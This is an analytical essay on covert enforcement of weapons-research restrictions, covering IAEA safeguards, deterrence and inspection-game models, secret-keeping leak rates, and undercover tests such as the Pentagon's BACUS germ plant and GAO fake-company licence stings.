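# Covert Enforcement of Research Restrictions: When Hidden Monitoring Can Work, and Why Software Is Hard

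## What covert enforcement of research restrictions means

Laws and treaties forbid some research outright and allow other research only under licence. Covert enforcement means policing those rules by methods the researcher does not see, such as undercover agents, informants, tracked shipments and distant sensors. In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to own machines containing radioactive material. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) told a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security* that the licence came in about four weeks. The investigators had also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew that application when the examiner said she would visit the company's office first.

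In that test, a hidden auditor watched a regulator. More often, the hidden party is a state watching a researcher, a supplier or another state.

*Restricted research* is research that a law or agreement forbids or allows only under supervision. Developing a biological weapon is forbidden, for example, while growing anthrax bacteria in a registered American laboratory is allowed under supervision. Much of the difficulty in enforcing these restrictions comes from *dual-use* work, which has both lawful and forbidden uses. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and a team studying how a virus spreads may do much of what a weapons team would do. An enforcer therefore can't establish a violation just by seeing the equipment.

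### Four ways to enforce a restriction

Declared inspection is the most familiar kind of monitoring. An organisation tells an inspectorate what it has, and inspectors come to check, by appointment or at short notice. Everyone involved knows who the inspectors are. These inspections can miss *undeclared activity*, which is work or material that someone should have reported but did not.

*Covert monitoring* means gathering evidence of violations without the watched person knowing that anyone is watching, or how. Police forces and intelligence services intercept messages, recruit informants inside laboratories and run *sting operations*, in which agents pose as buyers, sellers or recruiters to catch willing violators. Monitoring can be covert even when the person expects it. For example, a weapons scientist may assume that a foreign service listens to his telephone but not know that his deputy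 works for that service.

*Indirect monitoring* means inferring forbidden work from its inputs, traces or effects instead of observing the work itself. An observable trace of an activity is its *signature*, such as an isotope, a power draw or an unusual purchase. Indirect monitoring can be secret or open. Under the first START treaty, which cut the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union, the two sides monitored each other mainly by satellite and agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Such satellites are part of a state's *national technical means*, its own satellites, sensors and signals interception for checking on other states. Each side knew the satellites were overhead but had to guess how much they could detect, so the monitoring was partly open and partly secret.

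The remaining way is to rely on people who come forward. A *human source* is a person who reports from inside, such as an informant, defector, whistleblower or undercover agent. An agency recruits or plants some of these people and can ask them for a particular document or sample, so they are part of covert monitoring. Others decide on their own to talk, perhaps years after the violation began. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors, rather than any treaty mechanism, exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Governments try to get such people to talk sooner. The United States recently offered up to 20 million dollars for information on Iran's nuclear programme, as reported in Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, while Iran was keeping international inspectors out of nearly all its sites.

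### Suspicion, a location, evidence for a court

Monitoring can give an enforcer reason to suspect a violation, a place to look, or proof that a court will accept. A method that works for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

North Korea in the early 1990s is a fairly clear example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites within the United Nations system, first had only a suspicion, because its own checks had found an anomaly that cast doubt on the country's first declaration of nuclear material. Satellite pictures from a member state then gave it specific locations. They pointed to two undeclared sites where inspectors could sample waste and learn whether the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency's board called access to the sites essential and urgent. North Korea did not grant it, and in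 April the board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA's board only had to find that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons; nobody had to prove a crime. The burden of proof fell on the inspected state, and it still does. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, and in November the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted none of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

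In a criminal court, the prosecutor has to prove that a particular person did a particular thing, usually knowingly, and the defence may ask where the evidence came from. A satellite picture can show a building but not what the person who ordered it intended. A recorded conversation with an undercover agent can show intent, which is a large part of the appeal of a sting. An intercepted telephone call might also show it, but the service that intercepted the call may prefer losing the case to revealing how it listens. Inspectors or police therefore often use secret intelligence as a tip about where to go, then collect a second set of evidence that they are willing to show.

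Declared inspection produces good evidence of this second sort, since inspectors can sign for a sample and account for everyone who has handled it, but it works only in places they are allowed to enter. People who come forward can in principle supply all three: the suspicion, the address and the testimony. But they also have motives of their own. The opposition group that exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002 wanted to bring down the government, as Wasil and colleagues point out, and the IAEA carried out its own inspections before finding Iran in violation. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, had argued in 1991 for listening to such sources. He granted that outsiders might offer information for ulterior reasons, but thought refusing to look at it would be the worse mistake.

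### Known and unknown violators

Watching a known organisation differs from finding an unknown one. The enforcer can concentrate its effort on a known organisation by placing a source in the building, watching the site by satellite and examining the accounts. The hard part is interpreting the evidence, because lawful and forbidden work may look alike. Even then, the enforcer's knowledge can be incomplete. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but air strikes began on the day inspectors were due to visit, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

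To find an unknown violator the enforcer has to sift a whole population, and small error rates become expensive. Kutz and colleagues put the number of American licences for radioactive material at about 22,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of the licence holders are fronts, and that some check catches nine fronts in ten while wrongly flagging one honest holder in a hundred. Run on everybody, the check flags 9 fronts and about 220 honest holders:

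9 / (9 + 220) ≈ 4%

A flagged holder is a front about one time in twenty-five. Now take a single firm that investigators already think is as likely as not to be a front, and run the same check on it:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 99%

Only the starting suspicion has changed, and this explains why the same signature can be excellent for confirming a tip and poor for generating one. Blix told his board that no inspectorate can search a whole country without being told where to look.

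The other remedy, where the technology allows it, is a *choke point*, a stage at which everyone doing the work must go through a few suppliers or facilities. Unknown violators have to identify themselves there. The fictitious company of 2007 had to write to a regulator before it could buy anything, and the regulator then had the easier task of checking a named applicant. In a field with no choke point, the enforcer finds unknown violators only by luck or because somebody talks.

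### The main regimes

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Members other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material. For two decades, inspectors in practice checked only what states had declared. That changed after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, and the IAEA's board affirmed that the agency must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct.

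Since 1997 states have been able to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. As a matter of policy, the IAEA does not vouch for the absence of undeclared material in a country that lacks one. If a country has one, the agency may, after a long evaluation, reach its "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. In a June statement to the IAEA's board, the EU (2026) said that 75 states had received this conclusion and 63 more were still under evaluation. The agency applies safeguards in about 190 states, so most still lack the strongest assurance that the world's best-developed inspectorate can give. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, but it reports to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

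The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Legality depends on purpose, so one lab may lawfully hold an agent that is forbidden in another. The convention has no inspectorate, and members consult one another and exchange information voluntarily. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member request a challenge inspection of another with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse.

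National rules on dangerous pathogens fill part of the gap for laboratories and individuals, but not for governments. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program keeps a list of organisms and toxins that could do severe harm. Laboratories that hold them must register and accept inspections, the FBI screens the staff who have access, and possession without registration is a crime. Because the program regulates particular organisms, it restricts risky experiments with unlisted ones much less.

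Export controls restrict what may leave a country, and they apply to research because knowledge counts as an export too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the American rules for dual-use goods. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer can therefore violate export controls by explaining a controlled process to a foreign colleague in person. According to BIS's guidance page *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply if the colleague is a naturalised US citizen or US permanent resident.

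Export controls have a wide exemption for open science. BIS's *Part 734* places published information and software outside the controls, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files that produce firearms. It also exempts the results of fundamental research, which it defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. If a company decides to keep a result private, that result can come under the controls, even though the laboratory work is the same. The work's legal status therefore depends on a decision about publication, which an enforcer can't detect by monitoring isotopes or power use.

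For software, the problem is most acute in artificial intelligence, where several proposals would restrict the development of the most capable systems. Developers make such a system by *training* a model, which means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, often for weeks or months on thousands of specialised processors, or AI chips. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called *inference* and uses the same kinds of chip. Analysts compare stocks of chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

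### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers use mathematical models of deterrence to work out what an enforcer should reveal or hide when a violator weighs the gain from cheating against the risk of getting caught. The results are exact, but they hold only as far as real violators reason that way. Histories of secret nuclear and biological programmes show how discovery happened in practice, including by accident, but they cover mainly the programmes that somebody discovered. Court records of undercover cases show what persuaded a judge or jury, but only in cases against people who were willing to deal with an agent. Researchers use surveys and crime statistics to estimate violations that no authority recorded, though these miss whatever respondents forget or prefer not to admit. For AI, most of the material is technical analysis of what a sensor or an auditor should be able to notice,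 which is weaker evidence than a trial against someone who is trying to hide.

Ideally, all of these sources would give the *detection probability*, the chance that someone discovers a given violation within a stated time. Calculating it requires knowing how many violations there were, including those that nobody found. Only staged tests such as the GAO's give that number for certain, because the investigators committed the "violations" themselves. But the investigators also chose the methods, and in 2007 they made only two applications, too few to give a rate.

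## Models of when secret monitoring deters violations

How high the detection probability has to be depends on what a violator stands to gain and lose. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this comparison in 1968. In a simple version, a researcher who breaks a rule and gets away with it gains b, a researcher whom the enforcer catches loses f, and d is the detection probability. On average, breaking the rule is worth

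(1 − d) × b − d × f

which is zero or less once

d ≥ b / (b + f)

If a researcher would gain 1 from a violation and lose 9 if caught, in whatever units they care about, a one-in-ten chance of detection (d = 0.1) is enough to deter them.

The detection probability is a product, d = p × s, where p is the chance that the enforcer is watching and s is the chance that watching reveals the violation. If the work has a strong signature, with s = 0.8, then p has to be 0.125, and the enforcer can deter everyone by watching one researcher in eight, provided nobody knows which ones. If the signature is weak, with s = 0.05, p would have to be 2, which is impossible. Even an enforcer that watched every researcher all the time would only reach d = 0.05. Breaking the rule would still be worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, half of what it would be worth with no enforcement.

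Secrecy can keep p and s from falling, because people can't avoid an observer they don't know about and won't disguise a trace they don't know matters. But if forbidden and lawful work look the same to the observer, a hidden observer learns no more than an open one.

In the model, a heavier penalty can make up for a low d. With d at 0.05, a loss 19 times the gain would be enough to deter a violation, and with d at 0.01, the loss would have to be 99 times the gain. However, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of deterrence research that the certainty of apprehension deters crime far more than the severity of the sentence. That research is mostly about ordinary crime and policing, so it may not apply to a weapons scientist who works on government orders. Such a scientist can also lose only so much, and the government that gave the orders may protect him from any loss.

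### What to hide and what to announce

Becker's comparison treats enforcement as a fixed risk, but enforcers make choices too. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, define an *inspection game* as a mathematical model of an inspector who checks whether another party keeps to a legal obligation that it may want to break. The aim is to find the best inspection plan against a strategic cheater, ideally one that makes obeying the better choice. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, survey the method's uses outside arms control, in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. They treat the general problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which an inspector with imperfect measurements must balance missed violations against false alarms.

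A small example, with invented numbers, shows what changes when the enforcer has its own costs. Keep the gain of 1, the loss of 9 and the strong signature. Let watching cost the enforcer 1, let an undetected violation do 50 of harm, and let detection prevent that harm. Watching then pays for itself only if the researcher cheats with a frequency v of at least

v = 1 / (0.8 × 50) = 2.5%

If each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, the enforcer ends up watching 12.5% of the time and the researcher ends up cheating 2.5% of the time. If the researcher cheated any less, the enforcer would save money by not watching, and cheating would become attractive again. The penalty does not appear in the formula for the cheating rate, v, so in this game a heavier penalty lets the enforcer watch less but doesn't reduce cheating.

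The enforcer does better if it can commit in advance. If it announces that it will watch slightly more than 12.5% of the time, and researchers believe it, they have no reason to cheat. Bernhard von Stengel, a mathematician at the London School of Economics, has worked out a version that runs over many periods. According to the abstract of one of his talks, published by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, the inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy, as long as it has inspections left.

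A commitment to keep monitoring is hard to honour once everybody obeys, because monitoring then looks like a waste of money. A published budget or a legal duty to inspect makes the commitment believable. A secret programme has neither, and outsiders can't check that it is still running.

The proviso "as long as inspections remain" shows when hiding inspections helps. Suppose an enforcer can watch a laboratory for only one month out of two, the laboratory can cheat in one of those months, and watching always reveals cheating. The laboratory gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 9 if it is caught. If it can see when it is being watched, it can wait and cheat safely in the second month if the enforcer watches in the first. The enforcer's best plan is then to watch in the first month with a probability of only 1/11, and the laboratory can still expect to gain 1/11 by cheating. If the laboratory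 can't tell when it is being watched, the enforcer can choose the month by tossing a coin. Cheating in either month then carries a 50% risk of being caught and has an expected value of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the laboratory does better not to cheat at all.

This only works if the laboratory knows that somebody watches one month in two. Deterrence depends on people's own estimate of d, even if it is wrong. An enforcer that doubles its undercover force and tells nobody will catch more violators but deter no one new until the arrests become public. A bluff can deter for as long as people believe it. An enforcer that wants to deter should therefore let people know that it watches and roughly how often it succeeds, but hide whom it watches, when and how. If it only wants to catch a group already at work, it has reason to hide everything.

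The most convincing way to advertise a detection probability is to bring a case, but a trial may reveal the sensor that found the violation. The next violator can then work around it, and s might fall from 0.8 to 0.05. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites work by Carnegie and Carson on the same problem between governments, a disclosure dilemma in which a state that publishes evidence of another's cheating may damage its own ability to detect cheating in future. Using secret findings only to tip off open inspectors avoids exposing the method.

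### How long a group can keep a secret

Some forbidden work gives off very little that a sensor could pick up, but it still needs people, and people talk. The usual way to model this is to give each insider the same small chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. With n insiders, a yearly leak rate r and t years, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − exp(−n × r × t)

If one insider in a thousand leaks each year (r = 0.001), a secret with 1,000 insiders has a 95% chance of coming out within three years. With 100 insiders the chance is 26%, and with 10 it is about 3%. The risk depends only on the number of insiders multiplied by the number of years, so it is the same for 100 insiders over 30 years as for 1,000 over three.

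If every leak led to detection, and deterrence required a 0.1 probability of detection, leaks alone would meet that threshold once a project had used about 105 person-years, or 35 people for three years. A smaller or quicker project would stay below the threshold unless the enforcer had another way to detect it.

The result depends on r, and the best-known attempt to estimate it produced a much lower figure. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have leaked long ago. He based his estimate on three real secrets that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis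 and kept withholding penicillin after doctors knew it cured the disease. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods.

For each case, Grimes assumed that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for the leak rate. For PRISM, an even chance over six years means a rate of ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116 a year, for the whole group, which is about four in a million per year for each of the 30,000 insiders. The last column of the table shows P calculated from his rates.

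| Secret | Insiders assumed | Years until exposure | Yearly leak rate per insider | Chance that a team of 1,000 leaks within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 1.2% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 1.3% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 52% |

Grimes used the lowest rate, the one most favorable to the conspirators. At that rate, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5% for ten years can have at most 1,257 members. This counts strongly against a moon-landing hoax, for which he assumed 411,000 participants, but it's discouraging for anyone who hopes that a secret laboratory will leak. For a 10% chance of a leak within three years, the project would need about 8,600 people at the lowest rate, or about 143 at the FBI rate.

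The headcounts are the weakest part of the estimate. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes himself says that far fewer people would have known of the programme. The journalist Martin Robbins objected that the true number could have been hundreds or even tens (Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*). The same calculation gives a leak rate of about four in ten thousand if 300 people knew, and about four in a thousand if 30 did. The estimated leak rate can therefore change by a factor of a thousand depending on how many people are assumed to have known, from well below the r = 0.001 of the worked example to well above it.

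The choice of cases probably has the opposite effect. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes concedes that this might inflate the leak rate but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. He may be right, but nobody can check without that count. Hagen also finds the three cases too different to give a common rate, and he repeats an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed them were not conspirators. Snowden, for example, came across a programme that others were running. Hagen accepts that all three were insiders, in that they worked in or for the institutions concerned. Being an insider is what matters to an enforcer, because a colleague who notices something odd can report it just as a participant can.

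Grimes also made a mathematical mistake. In one of his graphs, for groups whose members gradually die off, the chance that a secret had already come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then declined. A reader pointed out in a comment on the journal's website that a cumulative probability can't decline (nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. The results for groups of constant size, including the figures above, did not change.

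Grimes's formula has another oddity, which appears only with huge groups. He writes the group's yearly leak rate as 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where the simpler model has n × r. The two agree when n × r is small, but his version can never exceed one expected leak a year, so no secret can reach a 95% chance of exposure in under three years, however many people share it. In the 2016 paper, a secret shared by about 714,000 drug-company employees reaches 95% in 3.17 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes 2021) applies the lowest leak rate from that paper to theories about the pandemic but counts in weeks, and a secret shared by about 887,000 such employees reaches 95% in 45 weeks. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit. For a secret laboratory with a few hundred staff, the choice of formula hardly matters.

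A larger problem for enforcement is that a leak leads to detection only if someone with the power to act hears it, believes it and wants to do something about it. Hagen notes that the Tuskegee researchers published their findings in medical journals for years while the study continued. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and by Grimes's account they ignored him. Violators also need to keep the secret only for as long as the work lasts, so exposure after 25 years may be no use to an enforcer. And even a very large organisation can keep a secret, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did for years, which is hard to reconcile with a leak rate anywhere near 0.001.

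Still, governments can raise r by offering rewards and protection to people who talk, and a state running a secret programme can lower it by threatening participants' families or making sure that most participants know only a fragment of the plan. An enforcer can also place an agent inside who is almost certain to report. The agent partly makes up for a missing physical signature, because someone in the room can hear what the work is for. But the enforcer has to know which group to infiltrate, and getting an agent in is much easier in an organisation of a thousand that is always hiring than in a group of ten old friends.

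### When monitoring reveals too much

An enforcer that can't see enough from outside can ask for access. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain why states so often refuse. Inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons will also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to satisfy the monitoring state without making the monitored state unsafe, and in many cases no arrangement does both.

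Their model has a state A that monitors and a state B that may arm. In each period B can pay a cost k to try to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. B may stay closed to inspectors, in which case A has only its spies, intercepts and satellites, and these reveal an attempt with probability τ. Coe and Vaynman allow for missed violations but not for false alarms. A deal without inspectors can hold only if

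δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it limits how much A can reward B for restraint. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward B would forfeit, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the attempt succeeded and became obvious or because A's intelligence services detected it. The right side is B's expected gain from the attempt, minus the cost of making it.

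With invented numbers again, let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, G = 10 and S = 2. Then τ has to be at least 0.33 in each period. If S is only 1, τ has to be at least 0.77. If S is 0.7, τ would have to be at least 1.14, which is above 1, so no intelligence service could make the deal work. In Becker's comparison the enforcer could in principle raise f without limit, but in a deal between states the penalty is mainly the loss of the deal, and it can't be larger than the deal was worth.

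Letting inspectors in raises the chance of detection, but it also strengthens A's position in a war or an arms race and weakens B's. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may include spies who recruit sources, organise coup attempts or pick targets for air strikes. On their reading, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections of Iraq in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow it, not because it was hiding weapons. As a result, the inspectors could never give enough assurance that the weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. An enforcer that treated obstruction as a sign of guilt would have been wrong about Iraq.

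Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany was weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the construction of capital ships, the largest warships, which each side could verify by espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own. By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics as the obstacle to agreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy only because the monitoring they would accept is too intrusive for the other side. That's plausible, but outsiders can't easily separate the two explanations, since a government that dislikes a treaty for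 other reasons can say that inspectors are spies.

The test-ban talks of 1963 show how unreliable remote detection can lead to a dispute over access. Instruments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed inspectors.

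Covert monitoring avoids the bargaining because nobody has to agree to it, which makes it tempting where states refuse inspectors. Whether it can work there depends on the technology. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe classify technologies by their *distinguishability*, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and their *integration*, which is how widely they are used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Distinguishability depends on factors such as size and shape, whether the civilian and military versions need different production lines, where and how people deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. A monitor has to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if the technology is also highly integrated, looking closely exposes many unrelated secrets.

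Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 kinds of military technology in this way. Long-range ballistic missiles are distinguishable and have few uses, and states have limited them. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but also has few uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else. Aircraft and naval vessels are easy to recognise but widely used, and agreements on them have relied on national intelligence or on inspections with limited access. Where a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, as with drones, cyber weapons and many space systems, they found almost no agreements. Biotechnology has the same difficulty. In Daley's summary of their argument, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the building around it may be full of commercial secrets.

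Integration matters less for a hidden observer than for an inspector, because the hidden observer doesn't ask permission, but low distinguishability is equally bad for both. Daley places large clusters of AI training chips somewhere between missile silos and fermenters, because they are big and use a lot of power but also run permitted research, commercial products and intelligence work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly expect a state acting alone to see roughly what another is investing in chips and power, but not to know reliably what the chips are computing.

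### Six conditions

Each part of these models gives a condition that one can look for in a real field. Covert enforcement has better prospects when:

1. The forbidden work leaves a signature that somebody outside the group can pick up. Without one, s stays low and watching more people achieves little.
2. There is a choke point, which is the cheapest way to raise p.
3. The work needs a large team for a long time, which raises the chance of a leak and gives the enforcer more openings to recruit or place a human source.
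4. An observer can distinguish forbidden work from lawful work. A trace that both leave in equal measure isn't evidence of anything.
5. The enforcer has time to act between detecting the violation and its completion.
6. The enforcer can use the evidence without destroying its source, and a credible penalty follows.

Detecting a violation early enough to act matters more for some violators than for others. If the police arrest a smuggler after he has spent the money, he gains 1 and loses 9, so a detection probability of 1/9 is still enough to deter him. But a state that finishes a nuclear weapon may become too dangerous to punish, so it might face no penalty if it is detected late. The same may hold for software, since the violator can copy the finished product. Daley argues that a system that detects a prohibited AI training run only after someone has copied the model provides information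 but no warning.

The conditions also don't count equally. Some can substitute for others: a large team may leak even if its work has no physical signature, and a choke point may be unnecessary if a satellite can see every site. Others multiply, so one very low probability can make effective detection unlikely even when the rest are high. For example, an enforcer might watch a state programme with probability 0.5. Watching might reveal the work with probability 0.8, the discovery might come in time with probability 0.7, and the evidence might be good enough to bring a penalty with probability 0.5. The chance of effective detection is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 14%, enough to deter in the example of a gain of 1 and a loss of 9. If the 0.8 were 0.05 instead, the chance would fall to just under 1%, and the penalty would have to be more than a hundred times the gain to deter.

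## Undercover tests of nuclear and biological controls

The detection rates of 0.8 and 0.05 in the last example are made up. More realistic estimates can come from tests in which American officials, a newspaper and a university group staged violations, or harmless imitations of them, to see who would notice. These tests are the closest the subject has to controlled experiments, although most involved only a handful of attempts.

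### A germ plant in the Nevada desert

In the late 1990s the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction, set up a small plant for growing bacteria in a disused recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site. The project, called Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures (BACUS, also spelled BACHUS), was meant to find out whether a hidden germ plant gives off a signature that sensors could detect.

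A week before the attacks of 11 September, the New York Times published *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001). The article reported that Pentagon experts had built the project's plant from commercially available materials and had tested it only with simulants, harmless substitutes for the germs used in weapons. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) on the day the article appeared, spokeswoman Victoria Clarke confirmed both points and said the researchers were studying signatures of biological activity. She did not say whether they had found any.

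According to AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory*, the agency ran the plant twice, in November 1999 and August 2000, and spent $1.6 million. Lowy (2001) explained in *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* that the team wanted to compare winter with summer. The team placed sensors around the building and farther away, and looked for the kinds of traces that lead police to illegal drug labs, such as unusual purchases, smells and heat. None of the staff were germ-warfare experts.

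Lowy reported as a key finding that the plant had no significant signature. The evidence is thinner than later retellings suggest. Lowy supports the finding with a quotation from Craig Smith, an outside expert on bioterrorism. She also interviewed Jay Davis, who had run DTRA and overseen the project, but quotes him only on other matters. A DTRA spokeswoman told AlterNet that whether the sensors had picked up anything was classified. *Nevada Test Site*, a page on the defence website GlobalSecurity.org, likewise says that the public does not know whether the sensors succeeded.

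In 2011 the WMD Terrorism Research Center, headed by two former US senators, was much more definite, saying that the answer had been no and that even national technical means would be very unlikely to find such a plant. emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011), a blog post whose title puts the plant at the wrong site, quotes the passage and traces it to a book by Miller, one of the Times reporters. The center also said that the staff had turned the simulant into a weapon-grade product, but Davis had told Lowy that they stopped short of that to avoid breaking the treaty. Because the center may be wrong about what the plant made, it is not a good authority on what the sensors detected.

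The result is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. DTRA's silence isn't evidence either way, because the agency would have wanted to keep violators from learning to hide a signature if it had found one, and to keep them worrying if it hadn't. When a reporter asked Clarke why the work had been secret, she answered, "The less information we give them about it, the better."

BACUS also tested sensors, not people. The staff were doing approved government work, so a worried colleague had no violation to report. Even so, officials told the Times about the plant within two years of the first run. The Pentagon gave reporters a tour, so the disclosure was at least partly deliberate.

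The secrecy did diplomatic harm. BACUS, a programme for improving covert detection, was one of several secret projects, and officials admitted to Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same things. The Pentagon had not told the White House about the germ plant. Administration officials also told the reporters that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason why the United States had just rejected a draft agreement on inspecting biodefence sites, but Clarke flatly denied this.

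### Fake companies and radioactive material

The GAO's tests of radioactive-material licensing are much better documented. The IAEA sorts radioactive material into five categories by danger. Category 3 starts at an amount large enough to injure someone permanently, category 2 at ten times that amount, and category 1 at a thousand times.

Kutz and colleagues told the Senate that two suppliers agreed to sell the fictitious company of 2007 far more material than its licence allowed, enough to reach category 3, though the investigators never bought any. Only months before, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had sent its examiners a list of twelve checks on new applicants. But an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them, and visiting the applicant was optional.

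The NRC suspended licensing on 1 June 2007, the day the GAO told it the result, and eleven days later issued interim guidance that generally required a visit or a face-to-face meeting before a new licence was granted. By 2009 the NRC and the states that license on its behalf had to visit every applicant they did not already know. The NRC also told examiners to stop presuming that applicants were honest.

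The GAO's 2016 report describes how its investigators then tested the new system. They set up three companies, leased an empty unit for each and applied in three states for licences just below category 2. They did nothing to make the units look like real businesses, so that a careful official who visited would have good reason to refuse. Two regulators did not grant a licence. In the third state, the official accepted the company's promises and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. The investigators then got sellers to commit to supplying a category 2 quantity. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, stressed in the agency's reply that the GAO had succeeded in only one of three attempts.

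One success in three attempts gives very little information about how often such applications succeed. Even if the three regulators were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 91%. The sample was not random, because the GAO chose states that issued many licences of the relevant type and picked one of them partly because its programme had a history of weaknesses.

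The regulators' official ratings were also a poor predictor of which one would issue the licence. The one that did had satisfactory marks in every area of its latest NRC review. One of the two that refused had recently been under heightened oversight because of problems with its licensing staff.

A regulator can turn down a fake company without realizing that it is fake. After one of the 2016 visits, the regulator sent the company a list of what it still had to supply, including accurate drawings and a description of its security measures. An official would send a similar list to an honest firm that wasn't ready. The check stopped the purchase, but nothing in the GAO's account suggests that the regulator knew the company was fake. The state examiner in 2007 may not have known either, since the investigators withdrew.

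This matters for deterrence. In Becker's comparison, only certain detection deters a violator who loses nothing when stopped (f = 0). Suppose, purely for illustration, that each application has an independent one-in-three chance of success. Somebody who applies three times has a 70% chance of getting at least one licence:

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

The same person has a 96% chance of at least one refusal:

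1 − (1/3)³ ≈ 96%

If every refused fake application led to an investigation, most persistent violators would expose themselves. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes a procedure for this, under which an examiner who suspects an applicant must notify headquarters, and headquarters may pass the case to the FBI. But an examiner who thinks an applicant is merely disorganised has no reason to use it.

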